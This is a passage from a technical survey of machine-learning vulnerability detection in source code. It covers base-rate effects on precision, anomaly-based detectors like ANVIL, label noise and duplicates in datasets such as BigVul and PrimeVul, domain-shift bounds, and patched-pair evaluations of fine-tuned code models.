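Even if a function's text were always enough to tell whether it is vulnerable, classification would still be difficult because vulnerable functions are rare, as discussed earlier under label shift. Take a program with 100,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable. A classifier with 90% recall catches 90 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 99,900 safe functions, it produces 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged functions are then vulnerable, a precision of about 1.8%.

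In general, if a share π of functions is vulnerable, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

For half of its reports to be right, this classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, or one false alarm per 1,100 safe functions. Common datasets make the problem look much milder because so much of their code is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues put the vulnerable share at 47.9% for Devign and 4.5% for BigVul. With its original recall and false-alarm rate, the classifier would have a precision of 94% on Devign and 46% on BigVul.

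The reviewers in that study allowed themselves up to 15 minutes per function. At 15 minutes each, checking all 5,085 reports would take about 1,270 hours, or 14 hours for each real vulnerability. Few developers would accept that. Still, vulnerable functions are almost 18 times as common among the reports as in the program as a whole, so the list could be a good starting point for a faster, automatic check.

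### Looking for unusual code

A detector can also work without labels. If programmers mostly get things right, mistakes should stand out as departures from what they usually do. Engler, Chen and colleagues used this idea in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001) to find bugs in operating systems. They thought the biggest obstacle was that nobody had written down most of the rules the code was supposed to obey, so their tools inferred the rules from the code.

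Some of the tools looked for contradictions. An operating system kernel must not directly use a memory address it gets from a user's program. It has to copy the data with special routines. If a driver passes an address to one of those routines and also uses it directly, its programmer presumably thinks the address is dangerous in one place and safe in the other. One of these beliefs must be wrong, and a tool can report the conflict without determining which. This check found 35 security holes in Linux and OpenBSD. In the two versions for which the researchers also counted false alarms, 30 reports were real and 19 were not.

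Other tools counted. If code that calls `lock` goes on to call `unlock` in 999 places out of 1,000, the one exception is probably a bug. If the two calls occur together only once, it may be a coincidence. Engler and colleagues ranked suspected errors by

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of places where a rule could apply, e is the number that follow it, and p₀ is an expected share, typically 0.9. A rule that holds in 999 of 1,000 places gets a z of about 10.4, so its single violation goes near the top of the list. A rule that holds in three places out of four gets −1.

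Counting could catch the invoice handler from earlier if 40 other handlers on the site check who owns a record and this one doesn't. But if the shop's programmers never check ownership, the handler looks like the others and counting misses it.

### Measuring how predictable code is

Engler's team had to write a template for each kind of rule, such as "a must come with b". Language models offer a more general measure of what is usual. They assign a probability to each token (a word, name or symbol), given its context, and from this we can compute the cross-entropy of a piece of code with N tokens:

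H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | context).

A token with a probability of one half adds 1 bit to the sum, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10 bits. Code that resembles the training data therefore gets a low score.

Programmers write very repetitive code. In *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), Hindle and colleagues measured this with simple models that count short sequences of tokens. English text came to a little under 8 bits per token and some Java projects to under 2, where fewer bits mean more predictable text. Much of this regularity was local, since every project was more predictable for a model trained on other parts of the same project than for one trained on a different project. For applications in Ubuntu Linux, the median was 3 to 4.5 bits with a model trained on the same kind of application and 5 to 5.5 bits with a model trained on the other kinds. A model can therefore assign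 a low probability to correct code just because the code comes from a different project or kind of application than its training data.

Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, tested whether improbable lines are more often wrong. They collected 8,296 fixes for bugs of all kinds from ten Java projects and treated the lines that a fix deleted as buggy. In fixes that deleted at most two lines, the buggy lines scored about 1.7 bits higher on average than other lines. The difference shrank to about 0.8 bits when larger fixes were included, perhaps because those also delete lines that were fine. Repaired lines were more predictable than the buggy ones they replaced. In one case, a programmer had created a directory without checking whether the operation succeeded, and adding the usual check reduced the score from 9.2 bits to 5.3.

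Two of the paper's other examples show the method failing in opposite directions. One correct line scored high only because it used a logger that was new to the project. In the other, a programmer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The wrong line scored low because it was familiar from elsewhere in the code, and fixing it raised the score by almost 6 bits.

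Larger language models use much more context, but their scores still reflect many things besides correctness. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) measured perplexity, which is 2 to the power H, and found that it depends on the model and the programming language, so a threshold that works for one model and language may be useless for another. Comments also raise perplexity a little. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) adds that the first tokens of a snippet often score high because there is little context before them.

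### ANVIL

Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *ANVIL* (2026), apply the same idea to vulnerabilities. Their tool examines C and C++ code one line at a time:

1. It removes the line and keeps the code around it, normally the largest enclosing block of up to 500 lines.
2. A language model fills the gap with the line it finds most probable.
3. The tool computes the cross-entropy of the original line in that context.
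4. It checks whether the model's line is identical to the original.
5. It measures how unevenly the model spreads its probability over the ten likeliest first tokens.
6. It counts the elements in the original line's syntax tree, as a measure of complexity.
7. It rescales the results of steps 3 to 6 and adds them up.

Step 4 includes an exact comparison because cross-entropy can miss small differences. If the original has `a >= 0` where the model predicts `a > 0`, only one symbol differs and the average hardly changes, but that symbol may be the whole bug. Step 5 is based on a pattern in test data. When the model gives one token a much higher probability than the others, the line is usually harmless. When no token stands out, the line is often a simple declaration where many names would work. Vulnerable lines tended to fall between these extremes, so the tool gives middling values the highest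 score.

Wang and colleagues compared ANVIL with three supervised detectors, which are trained on labelled vulnerabilities, using code from projects absent from those detectors' training data. The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable line gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. ANVIL reached 61.8%, while the supervised detectors scored between 49.6% and 51.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Within vulnerable functions, ANVIL ranked a vulnerable line among its top three 31.3% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the best supervised detector.

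Part of ANVIL's advantage comes from the complexity of the code rather than how unusual it is. On another dataset, with 138 known vulnerabilities, complexity alone gave a ROC-AUC of 55.6%, compared with 66.3% for the full method. More training data didn't clearly help. The main model, CodeLlama-13B from 2023, did slightly better on this dataset than a larger 2024 model trained on about ten times as much code.

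A model trained on the repaired version of a program might reproduce the repair, which would make the vulnerable line look anomalous. To check for this, the researchers also tested ANVIL on 100 CVEs published after CodeLlama's knowledge cutoff. It scored 68.6%, so memory of published fixes can't explain the result. The model may still have seen the vulnerable code in training, because many of these flaws may have been in public code for years before anyone reported them.

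These scores are well above chance but far too low for ANVIL to work alone. On a set of about 360,000 lines, 924 of them vulnerable, its precision was 0.62% and its recall 15.6% at the threshold that gave the best F1. That means it flagged roughly 23,000 lines, of which about 144 were vulnerable. Most of the others were presumably like the new logger, unusual but correct. On a set with equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless lines, its precision was 52.75%.

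The method also works only if vulnerable code is rare in the model's training data, which is a problem if most bugs are familiar. The more often programmers have repeated a mistake, the higher the probability the model assigns to it, and the less it stands out. A model could be trained on every article about unsafe copying and still assign a high probability to an unchecked `strcpy`, because so many real programs contain one.

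### Searching for an input that breaks the program

Wang and colleagues used ANVIL's scores to choose starting inputs for fuzzers, since they didn't think developers should check its reports by hand. They kept only inputs that reached at least one of the most anomalous 10% of lines. This raised the average number of known bugs triggered in 24-hour runs from 36.2 to 39.6. The combination also found two new vulnerabilities in SFML, a multimedia library. The fuzzers confirmed the bugs by running the program, while ANVIL's scores only guided the search.

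This is detection posed as search. The detector gets a program P that it can run, together with an oracle O, and it must find an input w for which

O(P, w) = 1,

meaning that running P on w breaks its security in a way the oracle recognises. The input may be a file, a network message or a series of actions. Risse and colleagues suggest something similar as a replacement for classification, in which a model would have to produce a test case that demonstrates the vulnerability in its real context.

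Running the program provides much of what the classifier lacked. With CVE-2024-41010, a searcher doesn't need to notice that a field has the wrong type. It could find the bug by replacing one rule set with another and later removing the second, while a memory checker reports any use of freed memory. Undecidability also matters less, because checking one run is much easier than reasoning about all possible runs. Engler and colleagues say of tools that monitor running programs that any path they observe is possible by definition, because it has been executed.

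Wrong guesses also do less harm in a search. A searcher that tries a bad input can try another, whereas a classifier that wrongly flags a safe function gives a developer a false report. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of finding the bug within n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, this reaches 87% after 100 attempts. Real attempts are less independent because a model tends to make similar guesses, and more attempts won't help if it never proposes the right kind of input.

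Precision now depends mainly on the oracle. Suppose a searcher works through the 5,085 reports from the earlier example and triggers 60 of the 90 real vulnerabilities among them. With a reliable oracle, developers get 60 reports, all of them real, but 40 of the program's 100 vulnerabilities remain undiscovered.

A model that searches for bugs therefore needs different knowledge from one that classifies functions. It needs a reasonable idea of what might go wrong in this program, but doesn't have to decide which functions in general are vulnerable. Familiar bug classes are a good source of ideas. The model then has to work out how to reach the suspect code, including what format the input must have and which checks it must pass, which is the "reachability" half of Ptacek's description. Agents largely work this way, so an agent might find a bug that the same model would fail to classify from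 a single function.

The search must start from a point an attacker could reach. A test that calls the TensorFlow function directly with zero will always crash, but this doesn't show that any user of the library can make `num_splits` zero. When a search fails, the program may be safe, or the searcher may have tried the wrong inputs.

Checkers for memory errors are widely available, and one checker can work on thousands of programs. The invoice handler needs its own test. The test could log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice, and report a violation if the handler returns it. A model could write this test in a few lines, but only if it already had the rule that customers may not see each other's invoices.

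## Why do trained classifiers fail outside their own dataset?

An agent can run a program to check a guess, but a trained classifier has only its labelled examples. It needs thousands of them, and labelling code by hand is slow, so most researchers take their labels from past bug fixes. This shortcut is a large part of why classifiers that score well on one dataset often do no better than chance on another.

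### How a repair becomes a label

Developers record each change to a program as a commit, which shows the code before and after. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) describes how two popular datasets were built. BigVul's creators followed links from CVE records to the commits that fixed the vulnerabilities. They labelled the old version of every changed function "vulnerable" and the other functions in the same files "safe". Devign's creators searched GitHub for commits with security-related keywords and then filtered the results by hand. The tool behind *CVEfixes* (2021) automatically downloads the US government's vulnerability records, finds the linked commits, and stores the changed files and functions together with the weakness class from the record.

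Suppose a commit repairs the unchecked copy from earlier by adding an argument for the maximum length. Any function that calls the repaired one must then change too, and the programmer also tidies some spacing nearby:

| Function | Change in the commit | Label of the old version | Contains the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `manipulate_string` | Checks the length | Vulnerable | Yes |
| `read_form` | Passes the new argument | Vulnerable | No |
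| `print_banner` | Spacing only | Vulnerable | No |
| `close_file` | None | Safe | Nobody has checked |

Only one of the three "vulnerable" labels is right. The "safe" label may be right, but it means only that this commit did not change the function.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, measured how common such errors are. Three reviewers read 50 "vulnerable" functions from Devign and accepted only 24% of the labels. People had helped select Devign's commits, but many of those commits did not fix a security flaw. The paper also cites an earlier study that used a similar method on three other datasets, where the share of labels accepted was 25% for BigVul, 51.7% for CVEfixes and 60% for DiverseVul. These figures are rough, because the margin of error on 24% of 50 functions is about plus or minus 12 percentage points, and the reviewers also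 rejected a label if the flaw was spread over several functions. But Croft and colleagues, who studied a partly different set of datasets, also found that between 20% and 71% of "vulnerable" labels in real-world code were wrong.

### Copies, time travel and lopsided classes

Researchers usually split a dataset at random, train a model on one part and test it on the rest. If the same function is in both parts, the model can label it correctly by memorizing it. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes were exact copies of training examples. Some of BigVul's functions appear twice with opposite labels.

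Preparing code for a model can create more duplicates by making different examples identical. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) studied VulDeePecker, an early detector that extracts the lines around a risky operation and replaces names with placeholders, much as VUDDY does. After this processing, 67% of VulDeePecker's own data were duplicates. In the datasets where Croft and colleagues found many duplicates, 17% to 99% of the entries were duplicates, and removing them reduced a detector's scores by up to 82%.

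A random split also lets a model train on code written after the code it is tested on. The training set may contain the repaired version of a function while the test set contains the older, vulnerable version. Similarly, if one commit fixes the same mistake in five functions, four may end up in the training set and one in the test set.

Datasets are also unbalanced. Safe functions usually far outnumber vulnerable ones, so a model can get high accuracy by nearly always answering "safe". Some weakness classes have far more examples than others. Li and colleagues merged seven public datasets and counted 5,063 examples of improper input validation but only 39 of hard-coded credentials, where a programmer has written a password into the code. BigVul consists largely of memory errors, while CVEfixes has many examples of SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

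### The early warnings

By 2020, several research groups had reported detectors with F1 scores of around 85%. Chakraborty and colleagues tested four such systems on real code from the Chromium browser, the Linux kernel as packaged by Debian, and two other open-source projects, and F1 fell by about 73% on average. Many of the original training examples had been artificial programs written to demonstrate one mistake each. Retraining the detectors on real code helped, but F1 was still 54% below the published figures. VulDeePecker's precision, for example, fell from 86.9% in the original paper to 11.1% on the Chromium and Debian code, and retraining raised it only to 17.7%.

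The team then built its own detector, ReVeal, which represents code as a graph of how data and control flow through it and balances the two labels during training. It reached an F1 of about 41% on the Chromium and Debian code, compared with 30% for the best of the older systems. That was still far below the 85% that had made the problem seem nearly solved.

Ding and colleagues built a dataset called PrimeVul by merging four others, including BigVul and CVEfixes, and removing duplicates. They kept a function's "vulnerable" label only if its commit changed no other function, or if the CVE description pointed to it by name or by file. In the example commit above, `manipulate_string` would keep its label only if the description mentioned it, and the two harmless functions would lose theirs. In checks, 86% of the labels were correct under the first rule and 92% under the second. PrimeVul has 6,968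 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. The researchers trained classifiers on the oldest 80% of the commits and tested them on the newest 10%.

StarCoder2, a seven-billion-parameter language model for code, had an F1 of 68.26% when trained and tested on BigVul, but the same trained model scored 3.09% when tested on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised its PrimeVul score to 18.05%. The PrimeVul test set contained about 25,900 functions, of which 695 were vulnerable. We can calculate from the published accuracy and F1 that the BigVul-trained model found about 12 of these and raised about 70 false alarms, while the PrimeVul-trained model found about 85 and raised about 160. Both were about 97% accurate, but so is a program that always answers "safe". None of the five models the researchers trained for this test was more accurate than that program.

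Vulnerable functions are about half as common in PrimeVul's test set as in BigVul, which explains part of the fall in F1 from 68% to 3%. This label shift alone would have reduced F1 only to about 56%. The original 68% also overstated how well the model detected vulnerabilities. If only a quarter of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are right, a perfect detector would flag only that quarter, so its recall on BigVul would be 25% and its F1 about 40%. A model could then score 68% only by learning to predict the wrong labels too, for instance by memorising duplicated functions or recognising the kind of function that developers often edit.

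Better training methods helped little. When training penalised missed vulnerabilities more heavily, the models still missed around 90% of vulnerabilities with false alarms limited to at most 0.5%. Training the model to represent vulnerable and safe examples more differently raised F1 by three points.

These results are now dated, since the largest models in the main experiment had seven billion parameters and today's leading models are far more capable. PrimeVul is still in use, however. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses its 5,480 patched pairs to compare systems that look up similar known vulnerabilities before they answer. The systems search the older pairs and are tested on the newest. Researchers have also begun to clean datasets with language models and to test classifiers on data from outside the training set.

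### A test from outside the dataset

Li and colleagues did both in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*. Versions of the paper differ considerably, and the figures here come from the latest, dated January 2026, except where noted. The team started with 304,726 pairs of old and new functions from seven datasets. Removing repeated pairs, and pairs whose two halves were identical, left 100,736. Of the removed pairs, 177,909 came from BigVul and had identical halves. These were presumably just functions that no commit had changed, which BigVul includes as examples of safe code, so the removals don't mean that two thirds of the data were faulty. It is more telling that 54% of the pairs in CVEfixes were repeats. The datasets also overlap. DiverseVul, one of the sources Ding's team used to build PrimeVul, contains 71% of PrimeVul's pairs, so testing a DiverseVul-trained model on PrimeVul would reveal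 little about how it handles new data.

The test set, BenchVul, has 21 classes, reduced from MITRE's Top 25 because some entries overlapped. Each class has 50 vulnerable functions and their 50 repaired versions, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Only 190 of the 1,050 vulnerable functions are real. Nearly four fifths of the real ones are SQL injection, operating-system command injection or cross-site scripting, and none are memory-safety bugs. A language model wrote the other 860. It invented an application and an attack, wrote code with the flaw, repaired the code, and compared the two versions. A second model and a human reviewer checked the results.

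The training set, TitanVul, contains 38,548 vulnerable functions and their repairs, all from the same seven datasets. Here too, language models did most of the filtering. One assessed whether a commit fixed a vulnerability, a second critiqued that assessment, and a third gave a score from 0 to 3. In one case, the first model accepted a change that was labelled as a use-after-free repair. The second flagged that the change only converted a value's type, which doesn't stop a program from using freed memory. Six researchers later checked 400 of the remaining pairs and accepted 94%.

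The table shows the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, after training on each dataset. "Own data" means the newest 15% of the dataset it was trained on. The first column gives the share of pairs that reviewers judged to be genuine security fixes, where that figure is available.

| Training set | Genuine fixes | Own data | BenchVul, real | BenchVul, synthetic | BenchVul, C/C++ only |
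|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 70.3% | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.7% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 56.3% |
| CVEfixes | 52% | 51.8% | 83.7% | 70.2% | 74.6% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 53.8% | 65.4% | 72.0% | 76.3% |
| PrimeVul | 86% | 53.9% | 54.5% | 70.3% | 74.0% |
| CleanVul | 91% | 56.9% | 79.0% | 75.4% | 78.1% |
| SafeCoder | – | 53.1% | 54.1% | 54.6% | 60.2% |
| TitanVul | 94% | 59.0% | 88.1% | 78.5% | 78.2% |

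When each model is tested on its own dataset, the one trained on BigVul scores highest, but it scores lowest on BenchVul's real bugs, where it does about as well as random guessing. Training on TitanVul gives the best scores on BenchVul but only 59% on TitanVul's own data.

Classifiers usually do worse on unfamiliar data than on data like their training set, but this one scored 88% on BenchVul and only 59% on TitanVul's own test examples. The most likely reason is that BenchVul is easier. It includes only flaws that a reader can understand from a single function, while TitanVul's test examples include ordinary repairs whose meaning may depend on other files. The 88% therefore measures how well the model handles clear, self-contained cases, and its performance on typical commits is probably closer to 59%.

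An earlier version of the paper, by Li and colleagues, split each dataset at random. A model called UniXcoder, trained on CVEfixes, scored 71.3% on test data from the same dataset. In the latest version, which splits by date, the same model scores 51.2%. The team changed other parts of the experiment too, but much of the difference is probably because the random split let the model train on examples newer than the ones it was tested on.

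Li and colleagues also gave the functions to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two general-purpose models from early 2025, without training them for the task. The models classified 59% to 66% of BenchVul's real examples correctly, far fewer than the small model trained on TitanVul. Both are now several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### A bound on the damage

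In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a general limit on how much worse a classifier can do when its data change. Call the training mix the source, S, and the new mix the target, T. If ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of a classifier h on the two, then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

The distance term, ½d, depends on how often two classifiers of the kind we are training disagree. Each pair has a disagreement rate on the source and one on the target, and ½d is the largest gap between these two rates over all possible pairs. The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint rule, which is the single classifier of this kind with the lowest sum of source error and target error.

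The proof is short. Let h* be the best joint rule. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on the target than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Therefore

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*)
≤ ε_T(h*) + P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½d
≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h*) + ε_S(h) + ½d,

and the first two terms of the last line add up to λ.

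The model trained on BigVul had a source error of 29.7% and an error of 50.7% on BenchVul's real bugs, so the other two terms must add up to at least 21 percentage points. Wrong labels mainly increase λ. If a set has equal numbers of "vulnerable" and repaired functions, and only a quarter of the "vulnerable" labels are right, a perfect detector would have an error rate of 37.5%. A rule that fits BigVul better than that has to follow bad labels, which leads to mistakes on other code. A very flexible model might avoid this, and keep λ small, by using one rule for code that looks like BigVul and another for everything else. But ½d is larger for such models, because two of them can agree on all of BigVul and still disagree about other code.

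PrimeVul's labels are much better, so its λ is presumably smaller, and classifiers trained on it struggle with BenchVul's real bugs mostly because of distance. PrimeVul consists mainly of memory errors in C and C++, while the real bugs in BenchVul are mostly web flaws. CVEfixes has worse labels but many more web flaws, and classifiers trained on it do far better on BenchVul's real bugs.

The largest gap came from Real-Vul, a dataset whose "safe" examples are ordinary functions from the same projects instead of repaired versions of the vulnerable ones. Li and colleagues found that the small Qwen model had an error of 3.3% on Real-Vul's own data but 50% on BenchVul, so distance and λ together must add at least 46.7 points. A model can do well on Real-Vul by recognising the general look of risky code, but this helps little in telling a flawed function from its repaired version.

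For TitanVul, the bound holds but isn't useful, because the source error is already 41%. The upper limit it sets on the BenchVul error is therefore at least 41%, while the model's actual error there was 11.9%. Such a bound limits the error but doesn't predict it, so it is consistent with Ievtushenko and colleagues' finding that accuracy dropped most on a group of cases that was not the farthest from the training data.

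### Bad data or new kinds of bug?

BigVul's failure looks like a data problem. Its examples are in C and C++, so one might blame the web languages in BenchVul. But even on the C and C++ part alone, the BigVul-trained model scored 51.7%, while the PrimeVul-trained one scored 74.0%. Both datasets contain mostly memory errors, and they share many examples. They differ mainly in their labels, duplicates and choice of commits. (Most of the C and C++ tests are presumably synthetic, since BenchVul has no real memory-safety bugs.)

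An experiment in the earlier version of the paper by Li and colleagues comes closer to separating the two causes. UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul was 51.9% after training on BigVul, 64.7% after training on all seven public datasets with duplicates removed, and 76.7% after training on TitanVul. Moving from BigVul to all seven datasets adds new kinds of bug and new languages, along with some better labels. TitanVul is a filtered selection from the same pool, so moving to it adds no new bugs, but accuracy still rises by 12 points. Much of the failure must therefore come from the data.

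But twelve points may overstate the value of correct labels, because the filter in that version also removed flaws that a reader could not understand from one function, which made the training set more like the test. BenchVul's real examples came from the same seven datasets as TitanVul. The team removed duplicates between them and reported low average similarity between functions, but an average over so many pairs would stay low even if each test function had one very similar function in the training set.

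Unfamiliar kinds of bug do cause some of the errors. In the January 2026 version, every model did poorly on hard-coded credentials, a class with only 39 examples in the merged data. Li and colleagues then generated 100 more vulnerable examples for each class, together with repairs, and added them to TitanVul. Accuracy on hard-coded credentials rose from 58.7% to 86.3%. Some of this gain may come from the generator's style, because the same process produced all of the test examples for that class. But accuracy also rose on BenchVul's real bugs, which were not generated, from 88.1% to 93.2%. The generator works from a description of each class, so this remedy is easy to apply to known classes but unavailable for a type of flaw that nobody has described.

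Neither cause explains why scores stay so low on clean data similar to the training data. StarCoder2 still missed almost nine in ten vulnerabilities when it was trained on PrimeVul and tested on newer commits from the same collection. The small Qwen model got only 59% of TitanVul's own test examples right. Ding and colleagues suspect that the task is partly responsible, because the text of one function often isn't enough to tell whether it is vulnerable, and correcting the labels doesn't add the missing context.

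## Do detectors recognise the flaw or the code around it?

A detector can correctly label a function as vulnerable without recognising the flaw. In the usual datasets, vulnerable functions tend to be long and complicated, so a model that has learned only to flag long, complicated functions will still beat chance. Researchers use two tests to distinguish such a model from one that responds to the flaw itself.

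### Changing the flaw, or only the text

In a patched-pair test, a detector judges a vulnerable function and, separately, its repaired version. The two are nearly identical, so general features such as length are of little help. The other test uses behaviour-preserving edits. Researchers rewrite a function so that it looks different but does the same thing, and the verdict should stay the same. Here are both kinds of change applied to the unchecked copy, assuming that an attacker can pass in text of any length:

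```c
/* original: vulnerable */
void manipulate_string(char *string) {
    char buf[24];
    strcpy(buf, string);
}

/* patched: safe */
void manipulate_string(char *string) {
    char buf[24];
    if (strlen(string) >= sizeof(buf)) return;
    strcpy(buf, string);
}

/* edited: still vulnerable */
void a7(char *x9) {
    int n = 0;
    char buf[24];
    if (0) { n = 1; }
    strcpy(buf, x9);
}
```

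The edited version has new names and a line of dead code, which never runs. Swapping its two declarations would also be harmless, but moving the `if` line in the patched version below the copy would bring the overflow back.

A detector might follow any of these rules:

| Flag the function if... | Original | Patched | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing limits the length of the copy | Vulnerable | Safe | Vulnerable |
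| `strcpy` writes to a fixed-size buffer | Vulnerable | **Vulnerable** | Vulnerable |
| it contains no `if` | Vulnerable | Safe | **Safe** |

The `strcpy` rule passes the test with edits but fails the one with the patched pair, and the rule about `if` does the reverse. A detector needs to pass both tests before we can say much about what it has learned.

For each patched pair, a detector can flag only the vulnerable version, only the patched version, both, or neither. The margin is the share of pairs where it flags only the vulnerable version minus the share where it flags only the patched one. This equals its recall minus its false-alarm rate on patched code, because pairs where it flags both versions add equally to the two rates and cancel out. A perfect detector has a margin of 100 points, and one that guesses has a margin of about zero, however often it flags code.

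F1 is much less informative here. If half the functions are vulnerable, a program that flags everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, had F1 scores between 43% and 66% on PrimeVul's pairs, all lower than the score of a program that flags everything.

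### What the early classifiers had learned

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, ran both tests on six of the leading classifiers of the time, using eleven edits. On Devign's test functions, the classifiers' average accuracy fell by 2.5 points from 65.7%, but the drop depended on the edit. Renaming the function or its parameters lowered accuracy by about a point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the classifier, and adding a call to a new, harmless function lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1 points.

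Risse and Böhme also trained the classifiers on edited code, but this taught them to ignore only the edit they had seen. When the same edit was used in training and testing, the classifiers regained about two thirds of the performance they had lost. When the edits differed, the average loss on Devign grew to 3.2 points, slightly worse than without the extra training.

The patched pairs consist of the vulnerable functions in Devign and the repaired version of each. Average accuracy on these pairs dropped to 43.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Training on such pairs raised it only to 59.8%.

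Wrong labels can distort this test, because a function that was never vulnerable has no flaw to repair. Risse and Böhme found a flaw in 68 of the 100 "vulnerable" Devign functions they checked, whereas Ding's reviewers had accepted only 24% of a smaller sample from the same dataset as vulnerable. Even if the lower figure is right, bad labels can't explain a score of 43%, because a perfect detector would have scored 62% on the pairs. It would have lost marks only for calling both versions safe where there was no flaw.

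Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, looked for shortcuts that detectors might use. They reduced each function in PrimeVul to 23 numbers, such as how many loops, pointer operations and `goto` statements it contains, and trained an ordinary classifier on these. The classifier's F1 was 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for the best of five language models trained on the full text and 4.4% for random guessing. Using only the number of local variables gave over 90% of the F1 that all 23 numbers gave.

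Equal scores don't prove the language models use the same information. To test this, Weissberg and colleagues took earlier and later versions of each function from its project's history and measured how well changes in the 23 numbers predicted changes in a model's output. The numbers accounted for 42% of the variation for UniXcoder, 38% and 25% for two other small models, and almost none for the two models with about seven billion parameters. The researchers suspect the larger models rely on other simple features, since those models were no better at finding vulnerabilities. The researchers also call the link in the small models causal, which is a little strong. A real commit changes what a function does as well as how many variables it has, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of variables.

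### Patches against unrelated code

The most direct comparison is in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), for which Huang, Sun and colleagues built a test framework called TrapEval. They merged three public datasets, took about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions, and used them to make two datasets. The safe examples are 19,418 repaired versions of these functions in one dataset and 19,418 unrelated functions in the other. Both contain the same vulnerable functions, so any difference in a model's performance between them must come from the choice of safe examples.

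The researchers then fine-tuned five open models with seven or eight billion parameters, training them further on this one task. Each model learned either to give only a verdict or to write out its reasoning first. For the second kind of training, a stronger model wrote the explanations after being given the correct label, the weakness class and the developer's commit message. The table gives F1 in percent, first without written reasoning and then with it.

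| Model | Trained and tested on unrelated code | Trained and tested on patches | Trained on unrelated code, tested on patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.7 / 67.4 | 66.1 / 54.3 | 72.7 / 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.9 / 68.1 | 66.4 / 56.9 | 72.9 / 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.7 / 70.7 | 68.0 / 59.8 | 72.5 / 63.7 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 78.2 / 54.8 | 65.5 / 52.7 | 72.4 / 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 82.1 / 63.6 | 58.9 / 55.6 | 72.7 / 58.8 |

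Training on unrelated code is not good preparation for patched pairs, despite the scores in the last column. About 57% of the functions in the patch test were vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of about 73%. The models trained without reasoning came close to doing that. They flagged about 97% of the vulnerable functions and 94% to 95% of the repaired ones, a margin of two or three points. On unrelated code, the same models had margins of 50 to 62 points. They had learned a good deal about what kind of function tends to be vulnerable, but almost nothing about what a repair changes.

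Training on patched pairs helped a little, giving margins of 5 to 11 points without written reasoning. Wrong labels in the merged data are unlikely to explain margins this small. Each of the three source datasets is thought to be more than half right, so a perfect detector should still reach a margin of about 50 points. Missing context is a more plausible explanation, since the models saw one function at a time.

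With written reasoning, the models raised fewer false alarms on these pairs but missed more bugs. DeepSeek-LLM-7B, trained and tested on patches, found 73.45% of the vulnerable functions without reasoning and 46.31% with it. Its false alarm rate fell from 68.28% to 40.54%, so the gap between the two rates hardly changed. For the other four models, that gap shrank from about 10 or 11 percentage points to between 3 and 7, which means they became worse at telling a flaw from its repair.

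Huang and colleagues also applied seven edits to the test functions, including renaming, dead code and extra comments. F1 fell by 3.86 to 7.21 points for models trained without reasoning, and usually by about one point or less for those trained with it. The researchers interpret the smaller loss as a sign of robustness. That is reasonable for the unrelated code, but on patched pairs the reasoning models were close to guessing, and edits like these don't change the average score of a model that is guessing.

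The researchers also measured whether a model does better when a patch changes more of the text. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B had an F1 of about 50% on the most similar pairs and 63% on the least similar, but the link across individual cases was weak, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.07 in size. With reasoning, they found no reliable link. A human reviewer would probably also find a one-word repair harder to notice than a rewritten block, so this result is much weaker evidence of shortcuts than the false alarms on patched code.

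### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Models that explain their verdicts allow a different check, which is to read the explanation. This C function, simplified from an example in Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, contains a use-after-free:

```c
void evict(cache_t *c, int key) {
    entry_t *e = lookup(c, key);
    cache_remove(c, key);        /* removes entry e */
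    if (--e->refs == 0) {
        free(e);
        log_event(e->name);
    }
}
```

The function frees `e` and then reads its name. A model correctly classified the function as vulnerable but placed the error two lines too early. Its explanation relied on the outdated comment and treated `cache_remove` as freeing the entry, but `cache_remove` only deletes a key from an index. A benchmark that scores only verdicts would count this as a success, even though a developer who followed the explanation would repair the wrong line.

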